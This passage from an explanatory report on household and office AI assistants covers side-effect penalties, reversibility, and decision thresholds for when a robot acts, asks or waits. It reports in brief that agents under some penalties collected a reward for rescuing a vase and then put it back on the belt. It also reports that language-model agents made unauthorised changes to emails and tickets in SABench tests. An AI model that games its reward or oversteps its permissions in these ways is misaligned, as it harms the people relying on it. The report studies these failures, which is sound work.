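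A second baseline is what would have happened if the robot had done nothing throughout. The customer now gets the sushi, but the robot has an incentive to undo its own good work. In another test, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A home robot with the same incentive might catch Ben's phone as it slides into the bath and then drop it in to avoid the penalty.

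On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi test and 0.98 in the vase test, while the agents with the badly chosen baselines scored 0.

The third option, called the stepwise inaction baseline, is to compare each action with doing nothing from now on. The robot is penalized for each effect once, when it causes it, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back. However, this method may miss delayed damage. If the robot drops a vase from a tall building, it may not be penalized when the vase lands, because by then the vase would break even if the robot did nothing. The usual fix is to simulate the future at every step, once after the action and once after doing nothing, and compare the two.

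That repair doesn't always work. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent has to leave the house to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so it has no further reason to close the door. The paper therefore recommends comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the beginning, which gives it a reason to go back and close the door.

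But this also restores the robot's incentive to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Closing the door and putting the vase back both undo an effect of the robot's own actions. The robot should close the door because nobody wanted the vase broken, but it shouldn't put the rescued vase back because somebody wanted it saved, and neither baseline includes information about what people wanted.

Turner and colleagues compared several versions in five small grid worlds, giving the planning agents a perfect model of what would happen.

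| Version | Tests it failed |
|---|---|
| Attainable utility, nothing from now on | None |
| Same, compared with the starting state | Off switch; interfering with others |
| Same, compared with doing nothing throughout | Cancelling its own rescue |
| Same, but counting only losses | Off switch |
| Relative reachability, nothing throughout | Off switch; cancelling its own rescue |

Even the best version of the measure still has a weakness, because it depends on what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee over the seats brings no penalty by comparison. A robot carrying a pan of soup has the same problem if doing nothing means letting go.

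### What an intact vase reveals

Shah and colleagues point out that people have usually lived in a place before the robot arrives, so the present state of the place contains evidence of what they want. If a vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking round it on purpose.

Their algorithm describes what a person wants by a set of weights θ on features such as the number of broken vases. It considers the ways the person could have behaved before the robot came, and chooses the θ that makes the observed state s_0 most probable:

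P(s_0 | θ) = Σ P(past, s_0 | θ)

The sum runs over all possible pasts that end in s_0.

A made-up example shows how strong such evidence can be. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that Ana and Ben care about a vase in their hallway. If they care, the vase has a 90% chance of surviving a year of people walking past, compared with 5% if they don't. Finding it intact after a year raises the probability that they care to 0.9/0.95, or about 95%. For a vase on a high shelf that nobody goes near, the two survival chances might be 99% and 98%, so finding it intact would leave the probability at about 50%.

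The algorithm has the same blind spot. In one grid world, the robot walked through a vase that was directly on its route but far from any route the person would have taken. In the other tests, it avoided a vase, left a toy train running, and inferred from two apples in a basket that it should pick more. The researchers had to supply the features and rules of each world. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced much of that with learned models and reproduced a skill from a single snapshot, though only in a simulated body.

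The robot can learn something about what Ben wants from how much effort it took to get his desk into its present state. Desks get untidy by themselves, so if Ben works at his every day and it is still tidy, he must keep tidying it. The robot can then be fairly confident that he wouldn't want a parcel dumped there. A messy desk is weaker evidence of what he wants, because desks get messy without any effort, so the mess doesn't show that he likes it.

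A messy-looking desk may contain arrangements that rarely happen by accident, such as receipts in three separate piles, a book held open at one page, or a tiny screw on a saucer next to a pair of broken glasses. The robot should leave these alone even if it has permission to wipe up the crumbs around them. To recognize them, it needs to track features that distinguish these arrangements from clutter. A robot that counts only "papers on desk" could merge the three piles and register no change.

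The half-full mug is a poor case for this method, because Ben would leave it there whether or not he had finished with it.

### Whose future counts

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues suggest that side effects matter because somebody may want something else done later in the same place. A broken vase rules out every future task that involves putting flowers in it. They reward the agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks, each of which is to bring about one particular state, and treat all of them as equally likely. In a world without chance, the value of a future task is

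V = γ^max(n, n′)

where γ is a discount factor, n is the number of steps the task would take from the present state, and n′ is the number it would take if the agent had done nothing. Because only the larger number counts, the agent gains nothing by making a task easier than it would otherwise have been. It therefore has no reason to save Ana's sandwich from Ana.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticizes both the future-task method and attainable utility because the agent itself carries out the imagined tasks, so the methods protect only its own options. Suppose the robot puts Ben's mug on the top shelf. The robot can still fetch it in two steps, so with γ = 0.9 its own value stays at 0.81, and a penalty based only on its options is zero. But Ben now has to get a stool, so reaching the mug takes him six steps instead of two, and his value falls from 0.81 to 0.53.

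A household version could add up the losses for each person, using the tasks that person is likely to want done and the number of steps *they* would need to do them. The routine predictors could supply some of those tasks, but they would miss the rare ones. For example, Ana may need her passport only once a year, and if a robot has filed it somewhere sensible, she could miss a flight because she can't find it.

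Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper describes another approach, by Zhang and colleagues, in which the agent starts with a list of features it may change and asks its supervisor before changing any others. As with the permission record, Ana lists what the robot may change rather than everything it must leave alone, and the robot asks her about doubtful cases. The method requires describing the home as a set of features, so if the robot has no feature for the order of Ben's papers, it won't ask before rearranging them.

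*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes a softer alternative, which it attributes to Saisubramanian and colleagues. The robot learns from feedback which side effects people mind, and it may give up a fixed amount of task performance to avoid them. For instance, it might take twelve minutes on a ten-minute job to stay away from the chess game.

### Does this penalise helping?

The main objection to all these penalties is that they can discourage an agent from helping, because helping also changes the environment. Shah and colleagues tested this with a toy train that stops unless somebody puts in a new battery. Using up a battery is irreversible, so relative reachability penalized it, and when the stated task didn't mention the train, the agent let the train stop. Their own algorithm supplied a new battery because one had already been used and the train was still running.

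The objection is more serious for unprompted assistance than for instructed work. If Ana has asked for an omelette, her request is a good reason to accept some broken eggs. When nobody has asked for anything, the robot can weigh the penalty only against its own estimate that somebody would be pleased. If it gives the penalty enough weight, it will do nothing. Turner and colleagues saw something similar whenever λ was above 1. The agent never finished the job, because finishing ended the episode and so removed its chance to pursue any auxiliary goal.

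A measure of side effects should depend on whether a change can be undone, not on how large it is. Moving every chair in the flat so that the robot can vacuum is a large change, but anyone can put the chairs back, whereas throwing away a slip of paper with a phone number on it is a tiny change that may be permanent. Relative reachability with γ_r = 1 already gives moving the chairs a penalty of zero, because they can be put back.

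Reversibility alone isn't enough, though. A robot can't undo removing limescale from a kettle or mould from a mug, but nobody wants it to, and unlike losing the phone number, neither takes away an option that someone might care about. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state by how much people value being able to reach it, and learning the weights from human feedback. That would probably work better than equal weights, but it gives up much of the method's original attraction, that the robot could be careful without knowing what people care about.

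So a household robot should probably use these measures to decide when to doubt its plan, not whether the plan is good. A high score for pouring away the tea means that something will be permanently lost, but the robot has to ask Ben whether he minds.

### How far the measures have got

Almost all the evidence for these formulas comes from grids a few squares wide. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact form of relative reachability is impractical for anything more complex, because it compares every pair of states and needs a simulator to work out the baseline. A kitchen with 20 objects that could each be in any of 10 places has 10^20 arrangements. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that the measures require the agent to observe the state it is in, which it can't fully do in an open-ended setting. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*,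 adapted the attainable utility penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from separate overseers.

Most recent tests count side effects directly, without computing either formula. The clearest one for screen-based agents is SABench, from *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026). It gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Every task had a list of permitted changes, and a program counted any other change as collateral damage. The models made at least one such change in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the two finished similar shares of the tasks. Newer models have since replaced most of the ones tested.

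The models changed something without asking in 38.8% of runs where the request was ambiguous, compared with 8.4% where the target was clear. For example, when a user asked for "Alice's Q3 Plan email" to be forwarded and there were two, the right response was to ask which one, as the system instructions required. Among clear tasks that the models completed successfully, 4.1% still involved an unauthorised change, such as replying to a customer and also commenting on an internal ticket that nobody had mentioned.

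Telling the models to confirm before acting cut collateral damage by 52 to 71% in the three models tested this way, but also lowered the share of goals achieved by 13 to 17 percentage points. Showing a preview of each change lowered that share by less, but clearly reduced damage in only one of the three. These agents had instructions, whereas an agent that chooses its own jobs has more chances to go beyond what people want, so its rate of collateral damage could well be higher.

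*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) tested three robot-control models on 80 simulated tasks in kitchens, an office and a study. A collision meant moving an object unrelated to the task by more than 1 cm, turning one by more than 0.1 radians (about six degrees), or pressing on the furniture with a sustained force above 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of milk. Cluttered scenes had 6 to 15 objects in the robot's way.

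| Model | Success, no clutter | Success, clutter | Success in clutter without a collision | Runs in clutter with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 50% | 40% | 28% | 39% |
| π0 | 60% | 47% | 33% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 70% | 61% | 48% | 32% |

Even the best model hit something in about a third of cluttered runs. Six extra objects were enough to cause most of the harm, and most kitchen tables hold at least that many. Training in clutter helped a good deal. On 12 of the tasks, a version of π0.5 trained only in clutter completed 38% of the cluttered runs without a collision, compared with 16% for a version trained only in clear scenes. Nudging a salt cellar 2 cm counts the same as smashing a glass, because the test doesn't measure whether anyone would mind.

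A robot that avoids collisions can also cause harm if its plan is harmful. Son, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures*, wrote 942 household scenarios with hazards, such as a request to toast a sandwich that is still in its flammable wrapping. The best of the 13 language models tested, OpenAI's o1, produced complete working plans only 44.7% of the time. That model is now old, and later ones may do much better.

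An agent may also recognise a side effect but not accept the cost of avoiding it. *HarvestBench* (2026) shows language-model agents an animal in their path and the price of sparing it. Every model drove over wild animals more often than farm animals.

### What it takes to undo something

The formulas don't yet scale to a kitchen, so the most practical idea from this work is to check before acting whether somebody could reverse the result. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration by a software agent. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Deleting a sent email can fail the third condition, because the recipient may already have read it.

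Undoing an agent's action can cause new damage. In one test, an agent changed a file and somebody else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work every time, while a procedure that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit. Similarly, a household robot that tidied Ben's desk and was then told to put everything back might throw away a note that Ana had left there since.

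Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable at a known cost, hard to recover, and irreversible. They class physical changes as "hard to recover" and suggest asking about each one. This rule is too blunt for a home, where a robot would have to ask before moving a chair. People also disagree about which class an action belongs in. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings with an AI's help, the review matched only 75 of them, and nearly all its other ratings were more cautious. *POLAR* (2026) instead treats reversibility as a matter of degree.

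Designers can also make an action easier to reverse. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that only changing the agent's tools or workflow can do this, not better planning. If the robot has permission to clear the mug but isn't sure Ben has finished, it could pour the tea into a covered jar and leave it in the fridge until morning.

A robot or person also has to notice a mistake while there is still time to prevent the harm. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) marks the point of no return in 438 videos of household accidents and sets the last useful moment for a warning at 200 milliseconds before it. The vision-language models tested often missed important objects and were poor at timing. People may have hours to correct slower mistakes, but only if they can see that something has changed. For example, putting milk back in the fridge helps soon after it was left out, but not by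 the evening.

### A checklist before acting

A robot, or somebody judging one, can ask four questions about any unrequested action:

1. **Can it be undone?** The robot should know what the earlier state was, and take a picture first if the arrangement matters. A replacement doesn't count as undoing.
2. **By whom?** The person affected should be able to reverse it without the robot, which may be charging or in another room.
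3. **At what cost?** Count that person's time and effort, and anything others have done since that the reversal would destroy.
4. **Would anyone notice in time?** Compare when somebody will probably see the change with when it becomes permanent or starts to matter.

| Action | Undone? | By whom? | Cost | Noticed in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide the mug 20 cm along the table | Yes | Anyone | Seconds | Yes |
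| Stand the half-full mug beside the sink | Yes | Anyone | A short walk | Probably |
| Pour the tea away | No | Nobody | A fresh cup | No, it is gone at once |
| Stack the papers on Ben's desk | Only with a record of the order | The robot, or Ben from memory | Minutes to hours | Perhaps not until he needs a page |
| Hang a guest's scarf in the cupboard | Yes | Whoever knows where it is | Seconds | Not if she leaves without it |

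The robot stops and reconsiders if any of the four answers is bad. For the scarf, only the last answer is bad, and the robot can fix that by leaving the scarf on the hook by the door.

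## Deciding whether to act, ask or wait

The robot has estimated how likely Ben is to want his mug washed, and his entry in the permission record covers any mug he has finished with. It still has to use the estimate to decide whether to act, ask or wait. The usual method goes back to *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), a Microsoft Research paper about office software.

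### Four outcomes and a crossing point

The person either wants the help or doesn't, and the agent either gives it or doesn't, which makes four outcomes. Each has a utility, a number for how good the outcome is for the person. If p is the need probability, the expected utilities of acting and waiting are

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

EU(wait) = p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

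Plotted against p, each is a straight line. Waiting is better at p = 0, where the person certainly doesn't want the help, and acting is better at p = 1. The lines therefore cross once in between, at the action threshold p*. Setting them equal gives

p* = L / (L + G)

Here p is the probability that the act is wanted, and u is utility. The harm an unwanted act does is L = u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted), and the good a wanted act does is G = u(act, wanted) − u(wait, wanted). If L and G are equal, the agent should act when p is above 0.5. If L is nine times G, p has to be above 0.9.

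The agent can also ask. Asking is usually a little worse than acting if the person wants the help, because it interrupts them unnecessarily, but much better if they don't. So there are normally two thresholds for the probability that the person wants the help. The agent should wait below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the higher one.

The thresholds depend on the circumstances. In Horvitz's examples, the threshold for acting is higher when a person is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action bothers them more. It is lower when they are in a hurry, because missing help they want is worse for them then.

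### LookOut

Horvitz used this rule in LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program, Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to check their calendar or make an appointment, using a text classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment filled in. If it couldn't work out the day and time, it showed the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends this approach in general, because doing less but doing it correctly saves people from having to undo mistakes.

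LookOut's users could enter their own utilities, from which it calculated new thresholds, or set the two thresholds themselves. They could also switch it to manual, so that it acted only when they clicked its icon. In that mode it could still show a small red check mark whenever it *would* have acted. A household robot could copy this with a light or a daily list, so that Ben could judge its decisions before letting it touch anything.

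The paper has no figures for how often LookOut was right. LookOut's mistakes also did little harm, since a user could close an unwanted draft in a second.

### The mug in numbers

Suppose these are the utilities for Ben's mug:

| | Ben wants it washed | Ben doesn't want it washed |
|---|---|---|
| Wash it | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask him | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Wait | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The expected utilities are then

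- wash: 1.0p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.8p
- ask: 0.9p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 + 0.1p
- wait: 0.6p + 1.0(1 − p) = 1.0 − 0.4p

Waiting and asking are equally good when 1.0 − 0.4p = 0.8 + 0.1p, so 0.2 = 0.5p and p = 0.40. Asking and washing are equally good when 0.8 + 0.1p = 0.2 + 0.8p, so 0.6 = 0.7p and p is about 0.86. The robot should wait below 0.40, ask from there up to 0.86, and wash the mug above that. If Ben is out and can't answer, the robot can only wait or wash. These are equally good when 1.0 − 0.4p = 0.2 + 0.8p, so p = 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67, and the robot should wait below that and wash above it.

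Now suppose Ben's late grandmother painted the mug, and washing it would take off some of the paint. If he wants it washed anyway, washing it still has a utility of 1.0. But an unwanted wash now does damage that can't be undone, so its utility falls from 0.2 to −3. (Horvitz uses a scale from 0 to 1, but only the differences between utilities affect the thresholds.) The line for washing becomes −3 + 4p. It meets the line for asking when 0.8 + 0.1p = −3 + 4p, which gives a p of about 0.97.

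The lower threshold stays at 0.40 because the choice between waiting and asking doesn't involve washing. A higher penalty for a wrong wash therefore makes the robot ask more often, but not wait more often.

### What an answer is worth

Asking scores well in the table only because the robot will use the answer. At p = 0.7, washing the mug straight away has an expected utility of 0.76 and waiting has 0.72. If Ben always answers correctly and the robot does as he says, it reaches the best outcome either way, with a utility of 1.0. His answer therefore adds 1.0 − 0.76 = 0.24. Interrupting him lowers the utility by 0.1 if he wanted the mug washed and by 0.2 if he was still enjoying his tea, an average of 0.13, so the robot should ask. At p = 0.95, his answer adds only 0.04, which is less than the loss of about 0.1 from interrupting him.

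This difference between deciding with and without the answer is called the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied it to on-screen language-model agents, which asked a question only if its value exceeded the burden on the user. One test shows why confidence alone is a poor guide. The agent had to guess an animal for 1 point or diagnose a disease for 10. With 70% confidence in its best guess, a perfect answer would be worth 0.3 points in the first game and 3 in the second, but a rule that asks whenever confidence is below 80% would ask in both. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

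A question can reduce a robot's uncertainty without helping it decide what to do. The robot could ask Ben whether the tea is green or black, but it would do the same thing with the mug either way. Tang and colleagues point out that a question has no positive informational value if the answer can't change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its later options. They allow that it may still have social value. Ben may like being consulted even when the robot could have guessed his answer. And if the permission record doesn't cover the mug at all, asking can give the robot an option it didn't have before.

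Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tested the idea on ADAPT, a text simulation of cooking for people with unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. Their system, REVOIR, uses a language model to list and weight guesses about what the person wants. It then simulates answers to several possible questions and estimates how much asking each one would improve its plan. When it had examples of other users to draw on, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than an agent that always asked. The researchers had set the penalty for asking close to zero, so REVOIR asked few questions mainly because most further ones seemed unlikely to improve the meal. The users were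 simulated, though, and REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking.

In a separate question-answering test, REVOIR asked less when the user could easily correct a wrong answer. The same reasoning applies to some chores. If the robot slides Ben's mug to one side and he says "leave it", correcting the robot has taken him about as much effort as answering a question would have. But if the robot pours out his tea, he can't undo that by objecting afterwards.

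The calculation for the mug also assumed that Ben's answer would be clear and correct. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, did not assume this for a simulated robot arm that had just failed at a task. The robot could act on its own diagnosis or ask a person, whose answer was right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. A correct repair carried a penalty of 1 unit and a wrong one a penalty of 11. If the penalty for asking was 3, the robot should ask whenever its diagnosis had less than a 59% chance of being right. That threshold rose to 82% when the penalty for asking was 1 and fell to 24% when it was 6. When it was 10, the robot should never ask.

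The robot also has to understand the reply. When the simulated person stopped using the robot's terms and spoke more naturally ("it kept sliding right out of the fingers"), one model's accuracy after asking fell from 79% to 54%. If Ben answers "I'm sort of done", the robot may know little more than before. Pathak and Krishna also let the robot consult another of its own sensors, at a penalty of 0.5 units. For four of the six models they tested, this was the best choice once asking a question carried a high penalty. A household robot should similarly check whether Ben has put his coat on before it interrupts him.

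All these calculations cover one question at a time, but a robot may have questions about the mug, the post and the chessboard at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several software agents that share one person's attention. It proves that no rule applied to each task separately is always best, because every question can delay the others. It also finds that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking earlier, since it can keep working while it waits for the reply. So the robot might ask about the mug before it starts vacuuming. If Ben then drinks from the mug, the robot can drop the question.

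### What waiting is worth

A robot that waits can still act later, when it may know more, but the simple rule treats waiting as giving up the chance to help. Tang and colleagues therefore define the value of staying silent to include everything the agent could do afterwards. The agent should step in only if its best permitted action is worth more than staying silent.

Suppose the need probability is 0.9. Under the simple rule, the robot should wash the mug, because washing is worth 0.92, asking 0.89 and waiting 0.64. But if Ben always either finishes his tea or goes to bed by ten, and it is now 9:45, the robot will know for certain in fifteen minutes whether he wants the mug washed. If he does, washing it slightly late is worth perhaps 0.97 instead of 1.0. If he doesn't, leaving it alone is worth 1.0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 1.0, or about 0.97, which is more than washing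 now or asking.

More evidence helps even though the robot can't expect it to raise the estimate. If it could, it should have raised the estimate already. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which is about language-model agents deciding when to escalate a task, compares this to an option on a share. The option has value even if nobody can predict whether the share will rise or fall, because its holder can choose what to do after seeing the price. By ten o'clock the robot's estimate of 0.9 will have become either 1 or 0, and it will know what to do in both cases. If Ben has gone out for the night and nothing more will happen, the robot will learn nothing by waiting.

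A deadline can reverse the decision. Suppose Ben's friends are arriving in five minutes to play cards at the table. If the robot waits until ten, a wash that Ben wants will come too late to be useful, so its value falls from 0.97 back to 0.6. Waiting is again worth 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.64, so the robot should wash the mug now.

Deadlines can also make a failure to help worse. If leaving a dirty mug in front of Ben's friends has a utility of 0.1 instead of 0.6, the lower threshold falls from 0.40 to 0.20, and the robot should ask him even though he probably wants to keep his tea. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *PRISM* that their system for screen-based assistants gives a missed intervention a fixed penalty, although the harm grows as a deadline gets closer. A false alarm does less harm when somebody is visibly stuck.

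### Why one threshold isn't enough

It would be simpler to give the robot one threshold, such as 0.67, and let it do anything that Ben is more than 67% likely to want. The formula for p* shows what goes wrong. These are invented figures for three things the robot could do with a mug:

| Action | Good done if wanted (G) | Harm done if unwanted (L) | Threshold L/(L + G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide it out of the way | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
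| Empty and wash it | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Throw it away | 0.2 | 4 | 0.95 |

With a single threshold of 0.67, the robot would leave the mug in Ana's way when there was a 50% chance that she wanted it moved. It would also throw away mugs when there was a 30% chance that Ben wanted to keep them.

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, worked out separate thresholds for a robot deciding whether to carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. Here L is the extra penalty for wrongly acting instead of asking, and G is the penalty for an unnecessary question, which Derner sets at 1. Carrying out an ambiguous instruction has a penalty of 5 and asking about it has none, so the robot should be more than 5/6 sure that the instruction is clear before acting. For an impossible instruction, the penalties are 3 for attempting it and 1 for asking, so the robot should be more than 2/3 sure that the instruction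 is possible. For an unsafe instruction, they are 20 and 2, so it should be more than 18/19 sure that the instruction is safe. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a higher penalty than an ordinary question because a person who insists might talk the robot into carrying it out.

With more than two or three options, the robot needs a threshold for each change from one to another. Tang and colleagues give a general formula for the simple case in which only the need probability varies. Write the expected utility of option i as u_i + p × d_i, where u_i is its utility if the help is unwanted and d_i is how much better it is if the help is wanted. Options i and j are then equal at

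p_ij = (u_i − u_j) / (d_j − d_i)

The point where two options' lines cross affects the robot's choice only if both options are better than all the others there. For example, suppose the robot could also carry the mug to the side of the sink with the tea still in it, and this is worth 0.95 if Ben wants the mug washed and 0.7 if he doesn't. The line for carrying is 0.7 + 0.25p, which meets the line for asking at 0.1/0.15, or 0.67, and the line for washing at 0.5/0.55, or 0.91. The robot should now wait if p is below 0.40, ask if it is between 0.40 and 0.67, carry the mug to the sink if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and wash it if p is higher. The lines for carrying and waiting also meet, at 0.46, but this doesn't affect the choice because asking is better than both there.

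An option can also stop being the best choice at any probability. With only the original three options, asking has its biggest advantage at p = 0.67, where it is worth 0.87 and the other two are each worth 0.73. If Ben is on the phone and interrupting him lowers the value of asking by more than a further 0.13, asking is never the best choice. The robot should then go straight from waiting to washing at p = 0.67, though it may seem strange for it to ask less and act on weaker evidence because he is busy. In practice, the call will end, so the value of waiting would usually decide what the robot should do.

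### The utilities are guesses

The utility of 0.2 for losing half a cup of tea is a guess, but the robot doesn't need exact numbers if a reasonable range of them leads to the same choice. Suppose an unwanted wash has a utility between 0 and 0.4, and asking when Ben does want the wash has a utility between 0.85 and 0.95. The lower threshold then falls between 0.36 and 0.44, and the upper one between 0.73 and 0.94. If the probability that Ben wants the wash is 0.6, the robot should ask whichever figures are right, and at 0.96 it should wash the mug. At 0.85 the choice depends on the guesses, so the robot should ask, which is more cautious.

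People also differ in which mistakes bother them. Ana may hate interruptions more than losing the odd cup of tea. The robot could ask each person to set their own threshold, as LookOut did, but few people know whether theirs should be 0.7 or 0.8. A better question is "How many mugs would I have to wash correctly to make up for one I shouldn't have touched?" If Ben answers four, then L is four times G and his threshold for washing without asking is 4/5. Derner's design makes such settings easy to change because it keeps how bad each mistake is separate from the probability estimate. If Ben's preferences change, the robot can update his settings without retraining.

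The evidence is against replacing the calculation with a prompt that tells a language model the penalties for mistakes, at least for small models. When Pathak and Krishna raised the stated penalty for asking a question from 1 to 10, none of their six models adjusted how often it asked in the way the penalties required. Derner compared the calculated rule with a prompt that listed all the penalties, using three small models, and the rule had lower losses with every model on household instructions. But the rule had also learned from 432 labelled examples that the prompted models were not given, and its advantage was less consistent in new settings. Stronger models may well do better, but a few lines of ordinary code can do this arithmetic reliably.

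### The probabilities may be wrong too

The thresholds only work if the robot's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that Ben wants the mug washed on about 90% of the evenings when the robot estimates 0.9. If he wants it washed on only 70% of those evenings, the robot will still wash it without asking, for an average utility of 0.76 instead of the 0.87 it would get by asking.

Language models are often overconfident. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents consistently stated more confidence than their success rates justified, although their stated confidence was still useful for ranking cases from more to less certain. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, so lowering every estimate by the same amount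 won't fix the problem. In Pathak and Krishna's first round of tests on failed grasps, one model stated 50% confidence every time and another stated 100%, even when its answer was that nobody could determine the cause. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on a model's measured accuracy instead of its stated confidence.

When a model's probabilities are inaccurate, a threshold calculated by weighing the harm of false alarms against that of missed help can do worse than a simple fixed one. On an uncalibrated model, Fu and colleagues found that a fixed threshold of 0.5 had an F1 score of 81%, while the calculated one scored 47%, or 70% when it also adjusted for the estimated need. After further training, calibrating the probabilities only reduced false alarms from 25% to 23%, so much of the improvement had come from the training.

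Calibration isn't sufficient either, because a forecaster who always gives the average rate is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one case from another (*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, 2026). If Ben wants his mug washed on 64 evenings out of 100, a robot that estimates 0.64 every evening is calibrated, but with the utilities above it will always ask him. Derner ran into a similar problem when estimating confidence by asking a model the same question ten times and counting the answers. The ten answers were often unanimous, so the counts did little to separate one case from another. In two of six set-ups, an agent following a rule based on these votes alone never carried out a clear instruction.

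The robot can check its calibration by recording each estimate along with what Ben turned out to want. It will sometimes have to ask him about mugs it would otherwise have left alone, because it gets no feedback on those. But one household produces too little data to check calibration at the highest thresholds. For the painted mug, the robot has to know whether it is right 97% of the time or only 93%. Over a month of evenings, that is a difference between about one mistake and two on average, which is too small to tell the rates apart. When a threshold is that high, the robot should always ask.

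### Rare disasters disappear in an average

A robot that maximizes expected utility can do something no sensible person would allow. Suppose it carries hot pans through a kitchen where a toddler is playing. Each trip is worth 0.4 to the parents and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of badly burning the child, an outcome the designers have assigned a utility of −1,000. The risk lowers the expected value of a trip by only 0.1, so the robot would carry the pan. But at ten trips a day, the chance of at least one bad burn in a year is 1 − 0.9999^3650, or about 31%.

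The designers could give the burn more weight, but they would have to choose a large enough weight. The cap on severe risk that Tang and colleagues apply alongside the permission record doesn't need that weight, because it rules out an action before the robot compares utilities. If the limit for a bad burn is 1 in a million, the robot can't carry the pan past the toddler, however much the parents want dinner. It can still wait until the child has left the room or ask a parent to carry the pan.

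The cap applies to each action separately, so designers have to consider the number of actions when they set it. A risk of 1 in a million on every trip adds up to about 0.4% a year in one home. Across 100,000 homes, that would be roughly 365 burned children a year.

Nobody can confirm a risk of 1 in a million by watching a robot for a few weeks, and a language model's estimate of it is very unreliable. Even good test results leave considerable uncertainty. In tests of Derner's rule, none of the 142 unsafe instructions was carried out, but a robot that carries out 2% of unsafe instructions would still have about a 6% chance of achieving the same result. For the worst harms, designers should therefore rely on rules whose conditions the robot can check directly, such as never carrying anything above 50 °C while a child is in the room.

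Waiting can also exceed the cap. If oil is smoking on the hob, doing nothing may be the most dangerous option, and the robot should go straight to the emergency actions that Ben and Ana have approved in advance, without weighing how much it would disturb Ben.

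## Choosing the moment and the form of help

A robot that has decided to offer to wash Ben's mug can still spoil the offer by speaking while he is on the phone or reaching across him without warning. Several experiments have compared robots that wait for a request with robots that help without one. In most of them, the person and the robot shared a task with a known goal, so the results are better evidence about when and how to help than about how to guess whether someone wants help.

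### Helping whenever possible

*Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution* (Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues, 2016) compared three rules for when a robot should help. Eighteen people laid out food trays with PR2, a two-armed robot facing them across a table. Each tray needed four or six objects in the right places, and one object was off limits to the person, so nobody could finish alone. Everyone worked under all three rules, in varying order. Under one, the robot moved an object only when the person said "Robot, can you help me?" Under another, it helped when the next step took longer than it expected, which it treated as a sign of difficulty. Under the third, it made any useful move that didn't conflict with what the person was doing.

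| The robot helps | Its moves per tray (four / six objects) | First choice of | Last choice of |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request | About half of all moves | 4 people | 3 people |
| When it detects a need | 1.2 / 1.6 | 1 person | 14 people |
| Whenever it can | 2.2 / 3.0 | 13 people | 1 person |

People and the robot worked together best when the robot helped whenever it could. On the smaller trays, they moved at the same time more often than when the robot waited for trouble. People also finished both kinds of tray faster with this robot than when they had to ask for help.

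The paper also concludes that people preferred to control when help came, but this applies only in comparison with the robot that waited for trouble, so it doesn't contradict their first choices. That robot did little more than the one move nobody else could make, and participants called it "slow", "lazy" and "hesitant". When people controlled the timing themselves, they gave the robot about half the work, as much as the most active robot took on, rather than saving it for emergencies. So they seem to have valued control mainly as a way of getting enough help. When the robot did its share anyway, asking was just extra effort, although 6 of the 18 participants still said they would rather be in control.

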